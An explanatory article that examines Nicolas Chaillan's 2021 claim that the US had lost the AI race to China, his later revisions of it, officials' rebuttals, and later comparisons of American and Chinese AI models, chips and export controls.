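# Nicolas Chaillan's 2021 claim that the US had "no fighting chance" against China in AI

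## The resignation, the interview and Chaillan's corrections

Nicolas Chaillan, a French-born software entrepreneur, was the first chief software officer of the US Air Force from May 2019 to October 2021. About a week after he left, he told the Financial Times that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years, and that the contest was in his opinion already over. He was talking mainly about artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber security. News outlets in several countries repeated the remark as a Pentagon insider's admission of defeat. Chaillan objected to that reading on the day the interview appeared, and in 2025 he said he had always thought that the country was doing well and only the Defense Department was losing. Those are different claims, and evidence against one may not refute another.

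US officials were already worried about China when Chaillan gave the interview. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The technology news site Verdict quoted this warning alongside Chaillan's remarks. But the commission was advising the government on how to avoid falling behind, while Chaillan said China was already ahead.

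### The Air Force's software chief

Chaillan was writing code by the age of seven and running companies in France at 15, according to Nextgov's *The Air Force's First Software Chief Stepped Down*. The 2015 Paris terrorist attacks led him to government work. He became a US citizen and joined the Department of Homeland Security, where he worked on network security. According to Defense One's *US Air Force's First Software Chief Steps Down*, he moved to the Defense Department in August 2018 and became the Air Force's software chief in May 2019. Accounts that say he was software chief from 2018 confuse the two jobs.

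His task, according to a speaker biography from the software company Grafana Labs, was to move Air Force programmes to DevSecOps. This is a way of building software in which development, security and operations run together, so that updates ship in days instead of years. Air & Space Forces Magazine explained that the older "waterfall" method delivers updates far more slowly. Chaillan's team helped set up Platform One, a shared set of approved tools that military teams can use to build and release their own software, and updated the software of a U-2 spy plane in flight.

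So he knew first-hand how the Air Force bought and shipped software. AI was a smaller part of the job, though his team put some on jets. In 2025 he described his earlier background as security, software and cloud, and said he had not been "an AI guy whatsoever". He also had access to classified material, which outsiders cannot check. In 2021 he said that technology workers who despised the US military while their companies did business with China had not seen that material.

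Many reports overstated Chaillan's position. He was the Air Force's chief software officer, but Reuters called him the Pentagon's first chief software officer, and the German broadcaster DW went further, calling him an "ex-Pentagon chief" in its headline, *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). The Defense Department later named its own chief software officer, Jason Weiss, whose appointment Nextgov described as recent in October 2021. The confusion is partly understandable, because Chaillan also helped lead a DevSecOps initiative for the whole department and called himself the first chief software officer in the US government in his farewell letter, which MeriTalk quoted.

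### The resignation letter

Chaillan announced his resignation in a long LinkedIn post on Thursday 2 September 2021, and the Air Force accepted it the same day. Fox News' *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China* (2021) gives the date as 7 September, but this cannot be right because Air Force Times (2021) covered the post on 2 September. Chaillan planned for 2 October to be his last day, according to FCW's *Air Force chief software officer to resign*.

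The letter is mostly about working conditions and management. Chaillan wrote that he wanted more time with his children, and that the department had "underutilized and poorly leveraged" his 22 years in the industry. He said his office had no funding and no "billet" (an authorised staff position) that year or the next, and that he and the Air Force's chief information officer, Lauren Knausenberger, were still struggling to fix basic IT. He objected to the habit of putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no technical background in charge of systems for one to four million users, and compared it to seating an untrained pilot in a cockpit. By his count, the department employed 100,000 software developers, yet the services shared almost no code. He called its leaders' repeated refusal to make DevSecOps compulsory "borderline criminal".

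Chaillan gave the lack of money for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and commanders of all the armed services in one network, as one of his main reasons for leaving. He told Nextgov that it was the straw that broke the camel's back. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, had asked him to become the project's software chief and deliver a first working version within four months, so that there would be something to show besides documents. He drew up the scope of work from what the military commands wanted and started on it. The Joint Staff then told him that there was no money for it in the 2022 budget. The sum was $20 million, "a rounding error for the Department", he wrote.

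In early October, before the Financial Times interview appeared, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, cited the resignation at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing as a sign of frustration over the lack of investment in joint command and control.

Chaillan raised China near the end of the letter, five weeks before the Financial Times published its interview with him. He wrote that in twenty years American children "will have no chance competing" with a country so much larger. Taken alone, that forecast is as bleak as anything in the interview, but he went straight on to say that the United States could still win by being smarter and quicker and by building prototypes fast.

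### What the Financial Times printed

Katrina Manson interviewed him for the newspaper, and the interview, his first since leaving, appeared on Sunday 10 October 2021. The quotations below come from other outlets' reports of her article, chiefly Reuters' *China heading for global dominance in key emerging technologies* and Security Boulevard's *Ex-DoD Security Chief* (2021), not from the article itself.

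Chaillan said, "We have no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 ..."

The first sentence is an unconditional forecast, and the second is a claim about the autumn of 2021. They are a little hard to reconcile, since one places the defeat at least 15 years away and the other treats it as complete. Perhaps Chaillan meant that the outcome was already fixed and would become visible by then. He did not define the contest. According to Reuters, he added that "whether it takes a war or not is kind of anecdotal", so he did not mean only a military defeat, and he expected China to control everything from media narratives to geopolitics. Manson's summary was that Beijing was heading for global dominance through its advances in AI, machine learning and cyber capabilities. Chaillan blamed slow innovation, Google's reluctance to work with the military and long debates over ethics.

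The word "lost" seems to have come from the headline, which Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* gives as "the US has already lost the AI fight to China". Reuters opened its report by saying that China had won the AI battle, and The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* described the battle as lost. None of the quotations from Chaillan contains the word, but it is a fair paraphrase of "already over".

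Chaillan also told Manson that he planned to testify to Congress in the coming weeks about the Chinese cyber threat, partly in classified briefings. This suggests he still thought something could be done.

### The corrections of 2021

Chaillan responded within hours in a post on LinkedIn and Twitter. The Western Journal's *US Cybersecurity Official Resigns Because 'We Have No Competing Fighting Chance'* (2021) has the fullest text. "I never said we lost," he wrote. By his account, he had said that "if we don't wake up NOW we have no fighting chance to win" in 15 years. He added that China was already leading in AI and cyber, whereas some government-funded reports had put that lead ten years away.

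In the post, Chaillan adds a condition that is missing from the printed quotation (waking up) and gives a horizon of 15 years, where the interview had 15 to 20. He says as bluntly as before that China leads now. He doesn't repeat the phrases "done deal" and "already over", and he neither denies saying them nor explains them. His denial is therefore a better answer to the headline than to his own quoted words.

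The next day he told The Washington Times (2021) that "we have not lost the war but we need to wake up", which contradicts his earlier phrase "already over". For that, he said, the government should make agile methods (short cycles of building and testing) and DevSecOps compulsory for new programmes, and pay for software services that all the armed forces share. He pointed to SpaceX, which can update its software in a day, while the government takes one to five years.

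On 14 October he told Fox News that he had not resigned to admit defeat, and he repeated the sentence about waking up and 15 years almost word for word. He also gave a much nearer deadline, saying that people who thought the country had five or ten years to wake up were wrong because by then it would be too late. In another Fox News interview, *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*, he again said that the United States was running out of time.

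In December 2021, The Epoch Times printed a longer interview with Chaillan, *US Has Fallen Behind in the Artificial Intelligence Race*, from its series American Thought Leaders. The host, Jan Jekielek, said Chaillan reportedly believed the AI war was lost. "I don't believe we've lost," Chaillan answered, and then added, "China is leading right now." He said China led because it was adopting its own companies' technology, a reason he had not stressed in his first correction.

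Overt Defense wrote that Chaillan said the Financial Times had misquoted him, but "misquoted" is the outlet's word and does not appear in his post as any of these outlets reproduce it. The Financial Times does not seem to have answered him in public, and there is no published recording or transcript of the interview. He may have stated the condition aloud and had it edited out, as could easily have happened to the passage in his letter. He may equally have said something rash and qualified it when he saw the headline. The record fits both explanations, but it does show that he consistently rejected the idea that the contest was over from the first day onwards.

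### The 2025 version

Chaillan made a second, larger revision in February 2025, when Jekielek interviewed him again (transcript in Jekielek (2025), *The DeepSeek Psyop Explained*). When Jekielek reminded him of his 2021 warning and said he sounded more optimistic, Chaillan replied that he had "always said" the country was doing very well but the Defense Department "was losing". He blamed the misunderstanding on his French accent. He now said that American companies were ahead of Chinese ones, but that the Defense Department was not using the American companies' best products, while China's armed forces were rapidly putting weaker models into their networks and weapons. He said the department was "at least five years behind China" in military use of AI.

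Chaillan's accent cannot explain that much, because his correction of 10 October 2021 was in writing. In it he said that China was leading in AI and cyber, and he did not mention the Defense Department as the party that trailed. He did not describe the United States as doing very well in any of the 2021 statements quoted here. In December 2021 he said that China was "leading right now". In 2025, discussing the Chinese company DeepSeek, he said that its release "does not mean that China is leading right now" in such models.

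His 2021 statements give him a better case than that suggests. He was already complaining that the best American technology sat in companies the military could not reach, and he told the Washington Times that it would be "scary" if all the country's advances came from firms willing to work with China and not with their own government. He also told Jekielek that year that China led through adoption, which is close to his 2025 position. He can fairly say that the Defense Department was always at the centre of his argument, but not that he had always confined the claim to it, because a prediction about global dominance and media narratives is about more than one department.

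### What he was selling

Chaillan had a commercial interest in the subject throughout. Verdict reported that in October 2021 his LinkedIn profile listed him as founder and chief technology officer of Prevent Breach, a cyber security start-up whose customers included federal agencies. In the same week, he called some departments' cyber defences "kindergarten level". He told The Washington Times (2021) that he had agreed to advise the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, without pay.

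By 2025 Chaillan had a more direct commercial interest. In 2023 he had founded Ask Sage, which gives government users secure access to commercial AI models. About 65 per cent of its business was with the Defense Department, according to German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026). In the 2025 interview he accused the department of wasting money on its own tools when it should have been buying from companies. One of the tools he criticized, the Air Force chatbot NIPRGPT, competed with Ask Sage. He had complained about slow adoption before he founded the company, so he did not invent that complaint to sell a product. But his view that government is "not good at building products" seems newer, because he had left office proud of Platform One, which his own team of federal employees had helped to build.

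BigBear.ai, a defence analytics company, announced in November 2025 that it would buy Nicolas Chaillan's company, Ask Sage, and appoint him chief technology officer, CyberScoop reported. The company's release, *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage* (2025), put the price at $250 million in cash, and the deal closed on 31 December. Between the announcement and the closing, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a free AI service for its whole workforce.

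Chaillan's best-documented public remarks of 2026 are about that rival. When the Pentagon said in February that it would add ChatGPT to the service, he called the launch "stupid, wasteful and moronic" on LinkedIn, according to Koppelman and Spendley's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* (their publisher's investment fund was betting against BigBear.ai's shares at the time). He objected, among other things, that users had to start from scratch whenever they switched models. He granted that the department was moving, but said it was going in the wrong direction. German reported that he left his post at BigBear.ai that month, and GovCon Wire's *Kevin McAleenan Highlights BigBear.ai's Strong Financial Position in 2025 Financial Report* says he stayed on as an adviser. The company has since begun to retire the Ask Sage name for its defence customers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai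 Retires Ask Sage Brand, Rolls Out Air-Gapped GenAI for DOW*. In the remarks German quoted in April 2026, Chaillan discussed the market for secure government AI and did not mention China.

### Four claims, four dates

Chaillan's statements come to four separate claims.

| Claim | When he made it | When it falls due | What would show it true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest is already over | Financial Times, 10 October 2021; he denied it the same day | 2021 | True only if nothing the US did afterwards could change the result. A clear American lead in later years would count heavily against it. |
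| China leads now in AI and cyber | His post of 10 October 2021; AI again in December 2021 | 2021 | A comparison of the two countries' best AI systems and cyber capabilities in late 2021 |
| The US will lose in 15 to 20 years unless it acts | Financial Times, without the condition; his post the same day, with the condition and "15 years" | 2036 to 2041 | True if the US does not reform and China dominates. False if the US does not reform and still holds its own. |
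| The Defense Department is at least five years behind China in using AI | February 2025 interview | 2025 | The dates at which each country's armed forces put comparable AI into routine use |

People who cite Chaillan usually mean the third claim, but its condition makes it hard to disprove. If the United States is still competitive in 2041, he can say that it woke up in time. His October 2021 list of reforms reduces this problem somewhat because it is specific. Anyone can check before 2036 whether the Pentagon made DevSecOps compulsory for new programmes or paid for shared software services.

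## His reasons and the officials' replies

In the autumn of 2021 Chaillan gave seven main reasons for thinking that China would win: its larger population, its companies' duty to work with the state, Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, American spending on AI ethics, slow procurement under inexperienced managers, money wasted on hardware such as the F-35 fighter, and weak cyber defences. Most of these concern adoption, meaning the routine use of AI systems rather than the ability to build them. On 21 October 2021 he conceded to Fox News that American companies' AI was at the forefront, but said the problem was that the government did not adopt it. This supports his 2025 account of what he had meant, though he said it eleven days after the post in which he put China ahead without that qualification.

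### Population and compounding growth

Chaillan wrote in his resignation letter of China's "drastic advantage of population", and on 10 October he said the United States was competing against 1.5 billion people. A larger population has more potential engineers and more users, whose activity produces data for training AI. In *The Great Tech Rivalry*, a Harvard Belfer Center report, Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) found that China had four times as many new bachelor's graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States, and expected it to have twice as many new doctorates by 2025.

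They also said the United States could recruit from the whole world, an advantage China could not copy. Half of the leading AI researchers worked for US companies. Immigrants made up more than half of the graduate-level computer scientists working in the country, and over 90 per cent of the Chinese students who took AI doctorates there stayed for at least five years. Some of the talent from China's larger population was therefore working in the United States. Chaillan was himself an immigrant. Population alone is also a poor guide to which country will lead in AI, since India had about as many people as China in 2021 and was not close to leading.

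The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) called the population argument a "centuries-old racist trope". That seems unfair, because Chaillan used China's size in the letter to argue that Americans should build software faster.

He also thought lost time would be very hard to recover. He told Fox News that growth in AI is exponential because it compounds, and that China was speeding up while American agencies waited on red tape. Presumably he meant that each improvement makes the next one easier, so a small difference in yearly growth becomes a large difference in ability.

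As an example with invented numbers, suppose two countries start level, and the first improves by 20 per cent a year and the second by 15 per cent. After 15 years the first is about 15.4 times better than at the start and the second about 8.1 times, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. Now suppose the rates swap after year 5 because the second country reforms and the first slows down. The countries are level at year 10, and by year 15 the second is ahead.

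| First country's level divided by the second's (invented rates) | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates never change | 1.24 | 1.53 | 1.89 | 2.34 |
| Rates swap after year 5 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Rates swap after year 10 | 1.24 | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

Chaillan's conclusion therefore depends on the difference in growth lasting, and he gave little reason to expect that beyond his low opinion of the Pentagon's willingness to change. He told American Thought Leaders that "in 10 years, it will be too late to fix it". In the example, a country that waits ten years can still catch up in another ten. It would be too late only if something irreversible happened in the meantime, such as a lost war, or if the lead itself made the leader grow faster.

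In 2025 he combined the two arguments, telling Jekielek that AI could make one person as productive as 50 and that China already had more people. But if AI multiplies productivity equally in both countries, China's advantage from population stays at roughly four to one. This is therefore another argument about adoption, because AI changes that ratio only if one country uses it and the other does not. A country with a quarter of the people and 50 times the output per person would then be far ahead.

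### Chinese companies, Google and Project Maven

Chaillan told the Financial Times that Chinese companies had to help their government and were investing heavily in AI without worrying about ethics, Reuters reported (Faulconbridge, 2021). The policy behind this, military-civil fusion, makes civilian companies' technology and data available to China's armed forces. Chaillan told Fox News that China could use all of its companies' data for military purposes. He did not want the United States to compel its companies in the same way: "We don't have the luxury, but we also don't need to."

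Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), conceded in Defense One's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* that China had a massive advantage in data on its own citizens, but said that this was not the same as an advantage on the battlefield. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had made a point that supports this in Defense One's *China Is ‘Danger Close’ to US in AI Race* in March 2021. Companies' algorithms do well when they have plenty of examples, such as pictures of cats and dogs, but a military system may have to find a launcher of which the enemy has only one or two. Hundreds of millions of payment records are little help with that, although they might be very useful for surveillance.

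Cooperation required by law can also work poorly. Verdict cited researchers who found weak links between Chinese companies and the universities that did most of the country's AI research. The researchers also thought that many Chinese entrepreneurs preferred quick returns to basic research.

Chaillan contrasted the Chinese companies with Google, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon over Project Maven, a programme begun in 2017 that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. After thousands of its employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract. An article that June on the website of the Center for a New American Security (2018) mocked "Google's moral posturing" but granted that the row raised important questions about AI in defence and policing. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment called Maven America's most important military AI programme, and Manson, who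 interviewed Chaillan for the Financial Times, later wrote a book about it.

The Hill's *Former Pentagon official says China has won artificial intelligence battle* carried Google's reply to Chaillan. A Google Cloud spokesperson said the company was "proud to work with the U.S. government", had many projects under way, including some with the Defense Department, and would keep working with the military in ways "consistent with our principles". If Chaillan meant that Google had stopped working with the Pentagon, his complaint was out of date. But the last phrase left Google free to refuse military work that its principles ruled out, which was what he objected to.

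Chaillan acknowledged that the government was partly at fault. He told American Thought Leaders that most of the innovative AI companies had no security clearances, so they could not have done classified work even if they wanted to. He exaggerated when he added that American companies shut out of the Defense Department had "no choice but to work with the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), since they had plenty of other customers.

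### The money spent on ethics

The day after the interview appeared, Chaillan complained to The Washington Times that the department was being asked to "spend 50 to 60% of the AI funding we get on ethics". He gave no source for the figure and did not say which budget he meant or what he counted as ethics, so it is not evidence of how much the department was asked to spend. The share would be much larger if he included safety testing than if he meant only guidelines and the people who write them. In 2025 he complained again about the amount spent on AI ethics, this time under President Biden, but gave Jekielek no figure.

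In a March 2021 talk reported by Defense One, Groen had denied that ethics rules slowed the Pentagon down. He argued that commanders won't use AI they don't trust, and that trust comes from testing and checking that the system works where they mean to use it. If he was right, commanders needed some of what Chaillan called ethics before they would adopt AI. The JAIC's responsible-AI staff, for example, recorded where data came from and what it was for, which any careful engineer would want to know. But Groen was defending his own department's rules and gave no figures on delay, so neither man had measured the rules' effect.

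The contrast with China was probably real, but less simple than Chaillan suggested. Verdict noted that China had just issued its own AI ethics guidelines, which stressed privacy and users' autonomy. Published guidelines are weak evidence of what an army does, and the Pentagon's were more detailed than any China's military had made public. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had accepted ethical limits in July 2021, when he said the United States would compete to win but would not "cut corners on safety, security, or ethics".

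### Procurement, managers and the F-35

Chaillan's best-supported complaints were about how the Pentagon buys and builds software. He had watched it do so for three years, and other officials agreed with him. He told American Thought Leaders that the staff who buy the department's systems still had to take training in older methods. His office had built a course in agile methods, but it was not compulsory. In a letter that The War Zone quoted, he wrote that officers put in charge of large IT programmes without experience "do not know what to execute on or what to prioritize". He also wrote that he could have fixed the department's IT in six months if he had had the authority, which sounds optimistic for an organisation of that size.

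Groen had described the same weaknesses seven months earlier. Staff were still flying hard drives to remote bases because it was more efficient than connecting the networks, and he warned, "If we are not in an integrated enterprise, we're going to fail." In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, worried that the country had "lost the ability to go fast". Preston Dunlap, another Pentagon technology official, made similar complaints when he resigned after Chaillan. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon official resigns, issues warning about US losing technological battle*, he objected that parts of the department were competing with each other instead of with China.

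All of this evidence is about the United States, however, and a slow Pentagon would lose only if China were faster. Chaillan knew how long an American programme took, but neither he nor the officials who disagreed with him gave a comparable figure for a Chinese one.

His argument about hardware is weaker. He thought that the United States had spent heavily on huge single programmes such as the F-35 while China moved ahead in newer technologies, and that much of the equipment would soon be out of date. But his own best examples of military AI depended on aircraft, because his team had put AI software on F-16 and U-2 jets in 12 days. His dispute over $20 million for the JADC2 network also does not show that spending on fighters had left too little for software. By his own account that sum was a rounding error, so the department could have found it without cancelling any programme. It chose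 not to, so this is again a complaint about priorities and management.

### "Kindergarten level" cyber defences

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 supported Chaillan's remark about the cyber defences of some departments. Hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and got into the Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security, State and Defense, among others. Fox News mentioned the attack alongside Chaillan's remarks. But the US government had blamed it on Russia's foreign intelligence service, so although the attack shows that American defences were poor, it isn't evidence of whether China was ahead.

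He also feared for power and water supplies. If China meant to attack Taiwan, he told American Thought Leaders, it would make sense to cut off some American electricity first and keep the US military busy at home. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general with a new book on risk, said much the same that week. "I think our vulnerability is extraordinary," he told CNN, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China*. Chaillan's claim that "all the chips" the country bought came from China and might carry hidden code was weaker. Taiwan and South Korea made the most advanced chips, and Allison and colleagues judged that the United States still dominated the industry.

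### What the officials answered

John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, said Chaillan was "entitled to his views, of course." He said the department remained focused on advancing AI "in a responsible way", in partnership with industry and universities, and was building a workforce with the right digital skills. He added, "We know there's a lot of work to do ..." He did not claim that the United States was ahead, and he gave no dates or results.

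Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall met Chaillan but made no public judgement on the claim. A spokesperson told The Washington Times (2021) that Kendall had thanked Chaillan, discussed his recommendations for the department's software and left open the possibility of talking again. Chaillan took this as a sign that Kendall "really wants to make things happen". The meeting at least suggests that Kendall thought the criticism of software management was worth hearing.

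Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, denied the claim most bluntly, calling it "absolutely not true" in Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’*. He said the Pentagon had "tight integration" with industry and shared intelligence with allies, while China was "operating in a vacuum" and relied on cyberattacks to find out what the Americans had. Counting the military, the intelligence agencies, the rest of the government and their industrial partners together, he said, "we have the best AI technology".

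Iyer's argument does not answer Chaillan, who had never denied that American companies had excellent technology. Chaillan complained that the military could not get access to it, whereas Iyer counted it as though the military already had it. Iyer's remark about cyberattacks slightly helps Chaillan's case, because attacks are a good way to learn secrets only if the defences are weak. Iyer did concede that China was good at using AI to control its people. His words cover only surveillance and control, though Breaking Defense presented them as a concession about the use of AI in general.

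Chaillan replied on LinkedIn with a personal attack, which The War Zone reproduced. He called Iyer "incompetent", accused him of lying to the public about how much AI the Army's systems contained, and said Iyer must resign. He also said Iyer had ended partnerships with the Air Force and had the Army build its own cloud and DevSecOps tools, even though, in Chaillan's view, Platform One was "light years ahead". If true, this was the kind of duplication Chaillan had complained about in his letter. But he was not a neutral judge of Platform One, because his own team had built it.

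Groen came closest to answering the point about adoption. At a conference some weeks after the resignation, he said that nobody could match the US military in "tactical innovation", which covers use as well as invention, but he offered no comparison with China to support this. Defense One also reported that he conceded much of the complaint about management. He said that "there is a cultural change that has to occur" and that some people became so frustrated that they left. As remedies, he said the JAIC was setting up a joint common foundation, a shared environment in which the services could build, test and exchange AI tools, and had started a programme to help them fund and build AI faster. These were appropriate remedies, but the system he described was only just ready to begin.

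Senator Mike Rounds, who had raised the resignation at a hearing before the interview appeared, said it showed how hard it was to recruit and keep talented people in critical posts. He was speaking about staffing and investment and did not endorse the view that China had won. Chaillan had said he would testify to Congress within weeks and wanted part of the testimony to be public. He does not seem to have appeared at a public hearing, though a classified briefing might have left no public record.

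### Other assessments in 2021

Michael Orme, a China specialist at the research company GlobalData, agreed with Chaillan, telling Verdict, "The guy's right." He said China's leaders had a "Sputnik moment" in 2016, when a Google program beat a champion at the board game Go, and had since used surveillance data and military-civil fusion to close the gap. He expected projects such as Wu Dao 2.0, a large AI model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to secure China's position.

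The Next Web found the idea of a Chinese lead "laughable". It compared Baidu, worth about $55 billion, with Google, worth over $1 trillion, and cited the strength of American universities and of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. These are fair points against the claim that China led in AI in 2021, although market value is a rough measure of a company's AI. They don't address the claim about adoption, because Google's success doesn't give the Pentagon better software. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, told The Washington Times that it was "sort of laughable" to expect the military to lead AI research, but that the armed services should make more use of the results. "We haven't lost yet," he said, "but we could if we don't invest in the future."

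The Council on Foreign Relations' 2021 blog post *U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Is Still Possible* argued that being first mattered less than Chaillan supposed, because researchers published so many of their methods that no country could keep a technical lead for long. Success would depend on how well a military fitted AI into its work. On that point the post was nearly as critical of the Defense Department as Chaillan was, saying that much of the department's data was unlabelled, scattered and hard to share.

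The NSCAI had made the best-known official assessment in March 2021. Its 15 members, drawn from technology, business, universities and national security, wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" in AI within a decade if current trends continued. This is close to Chaillan's conditional forecast, but with an earlier deadline. The word "surpass" suggests that the commissioners believed the United States still led. Chaillan dismissed such reports on 10 October, saying that they always gave the country more time than it had so that nobody would be held accountable. He did not say what the commission had got wrong. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, had also ranked the United States first and China second in January 2021.

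The Belfer Center report of December 2021 was the most favourable to China of the detailed studies. Allison and colleagues called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI and said it had already overtaken the United States in many areas, including speech technology and facial recognition. China had passed the United States in total citations of AI papers in 2020 and had six times as many patent publications in deep learning, the branch of AI behind most of the recent progress. But the United States had seven of the ten most valuable AI start-ups and far more "best paper" awards at the main conferences. The phrase "full-spectrum peer competitor" came from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the NSCAI and reviewed the Belfer report before publication, so the report was not wholly independent of the commission's own.

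Even this paper treated Chaillan's "done deal" as an extreme view, which he "even went so far as to claim". Its own forecast favored China if the following decade was mainly about putting existing AI to work, and the United States if the decade brought breakthroughs in algorithms and hardware.

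## American and Chinese AI models and chips since 2021

In November 2022, thirteen months after Chaillan's interview, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Large language models, which learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it, became the main area of competition in AI, and Chinese companies had to catch up. These developments were closer to the decade of breakthroughs in which Allison and colleagues had expected the United States to do well. Wu Dao 2.0, the model that Orme had expected to secure China's position, had no success comparable to ChatGPT's.

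Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. But the best model is only one measure of who is ahead. The best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is Chinese, and Chinese models are often cheaper to use. The United States has far more of the advanced chips used for AI. These comparisons don't show how widely each country's businesses use AI, which is the measure closest to Chaillan's complaint about adoption.

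### Measuring a gap in months

A gap in test scores is hard to interpret because ten points might take a month or a year to make up. Researchers therefore often convert the gap into time. They take a Chinese model's score and count the days between when an American model first reached it and when the Chinese model did.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic. The launch date below comes from *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

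| Date in 2026 | Event | Kimi's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 reaches Kimi's later level | |
| 23 October | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 days |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights | 64 days |
| 3 December | Raschka's count; Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 368 | 93 days |

The lag grew from 52 days to 93, although neither model changed. The 52-day figure measures how quickly Moonshot caught up with Fable 5.1, while the 93-day figure measures how old an American model has to be before the best open-weight model matches it.

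Progress also comes in jumps, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two models rarely have exactly the same score, so an analyst measuring the lag must count from the nearest American model above or the nearest one below. The choice matters for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous. It scored 139.3 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 January 2025. In Epoch AI's list of leading models, OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 on 12 September 2024 and its o1 had scored 142.7 on 17 December. Counting from o1 gives a lag of 34 days, and counting from o1-mini gives 130. OpenAI presumably passed R1's level between those two dates. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' scores and compare those.

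### Export controls

The US government has tried to preserve the American lead in AI by restricting chip exports. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the tools for making them, without a licence. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks, and the American company Nvidia designed most of the best ones. Chaillan had worried in 2021 that America depended on China for its chips, but China depended on America for advanced AI chips.

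Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip that stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. A year later the department tightened the rules to cover the H800, and Nvidia brought out a weaker chip for China, the H20. President Trump's administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, relented that summer, and in December said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

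The controls were therefore never a complete ban, and some Chinese companies got round them with smuggled chips. The controls still seem to hurt Chinese AI. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) lists them as one reason Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind.

### DeepSeek and Chaillan's figures

R1 was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States, and American technology shares fell sharply. Many investors believed a Chinese company had matched OpenAI with a few million dollars and second-rate chips.

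Chaillan told Jekielek in February 2025 that this was "fake news". He said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips, had spent "a thousand times more" than it claimed, and had trained its models to pass the published tests. He said the models were well behind the latest ones from OpenAI, Google "and even Meta" in real use. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had found more efficient ways to train.

The spending figure he attacked comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model that DeepSeek then turned into R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. It stated that this covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so people who took it for the whole cost of DeepSeek's technology misread it.

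A rough calculation supports the figure. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ a second at most, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that practical rate, training would take about 2.4 million chip-hours and cost $4.7 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent. The check is not fully independent, because such estimates depend partly on how much text DeepSeek said it had used.

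Chaillan's two numbers are hard to reconcile. A thousand times $5.6 million is $5.6 billion, which would rent 2.8 billion hours of chip time at $2 an hour. Even running day and night, 50,000 chips would take more than six years to run for that many hours, and DeepSeek had existed only since 2023. He was nearer the truth if he meant everything the company had spent. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the published figure. It also estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 chips, but these were a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, and Nvidia had been able to sell the last two to China legally. So Chaillan had good reason to call the popular story misleading, but not to call DeepSeek's number "completely made up".

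He had less support for his claim that DeepSeek's backers had bet against American shares and made "hundreds of billions". By his own account, the announcement wiped out about half a trillion dollars. To make that much, the backers would have had to bet against a large fraction of all the shares that fell, and regulators would almost certainly have noticed.

Chaillan was partly right about quality. DeepSeek's R1 scored below OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini on Epoch's index, but above Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis later gave DeepSeek V3 a combined score of 94.1, compared with 86 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chaillan relied on private tests with his own company's customers, which may have favoured other skills.

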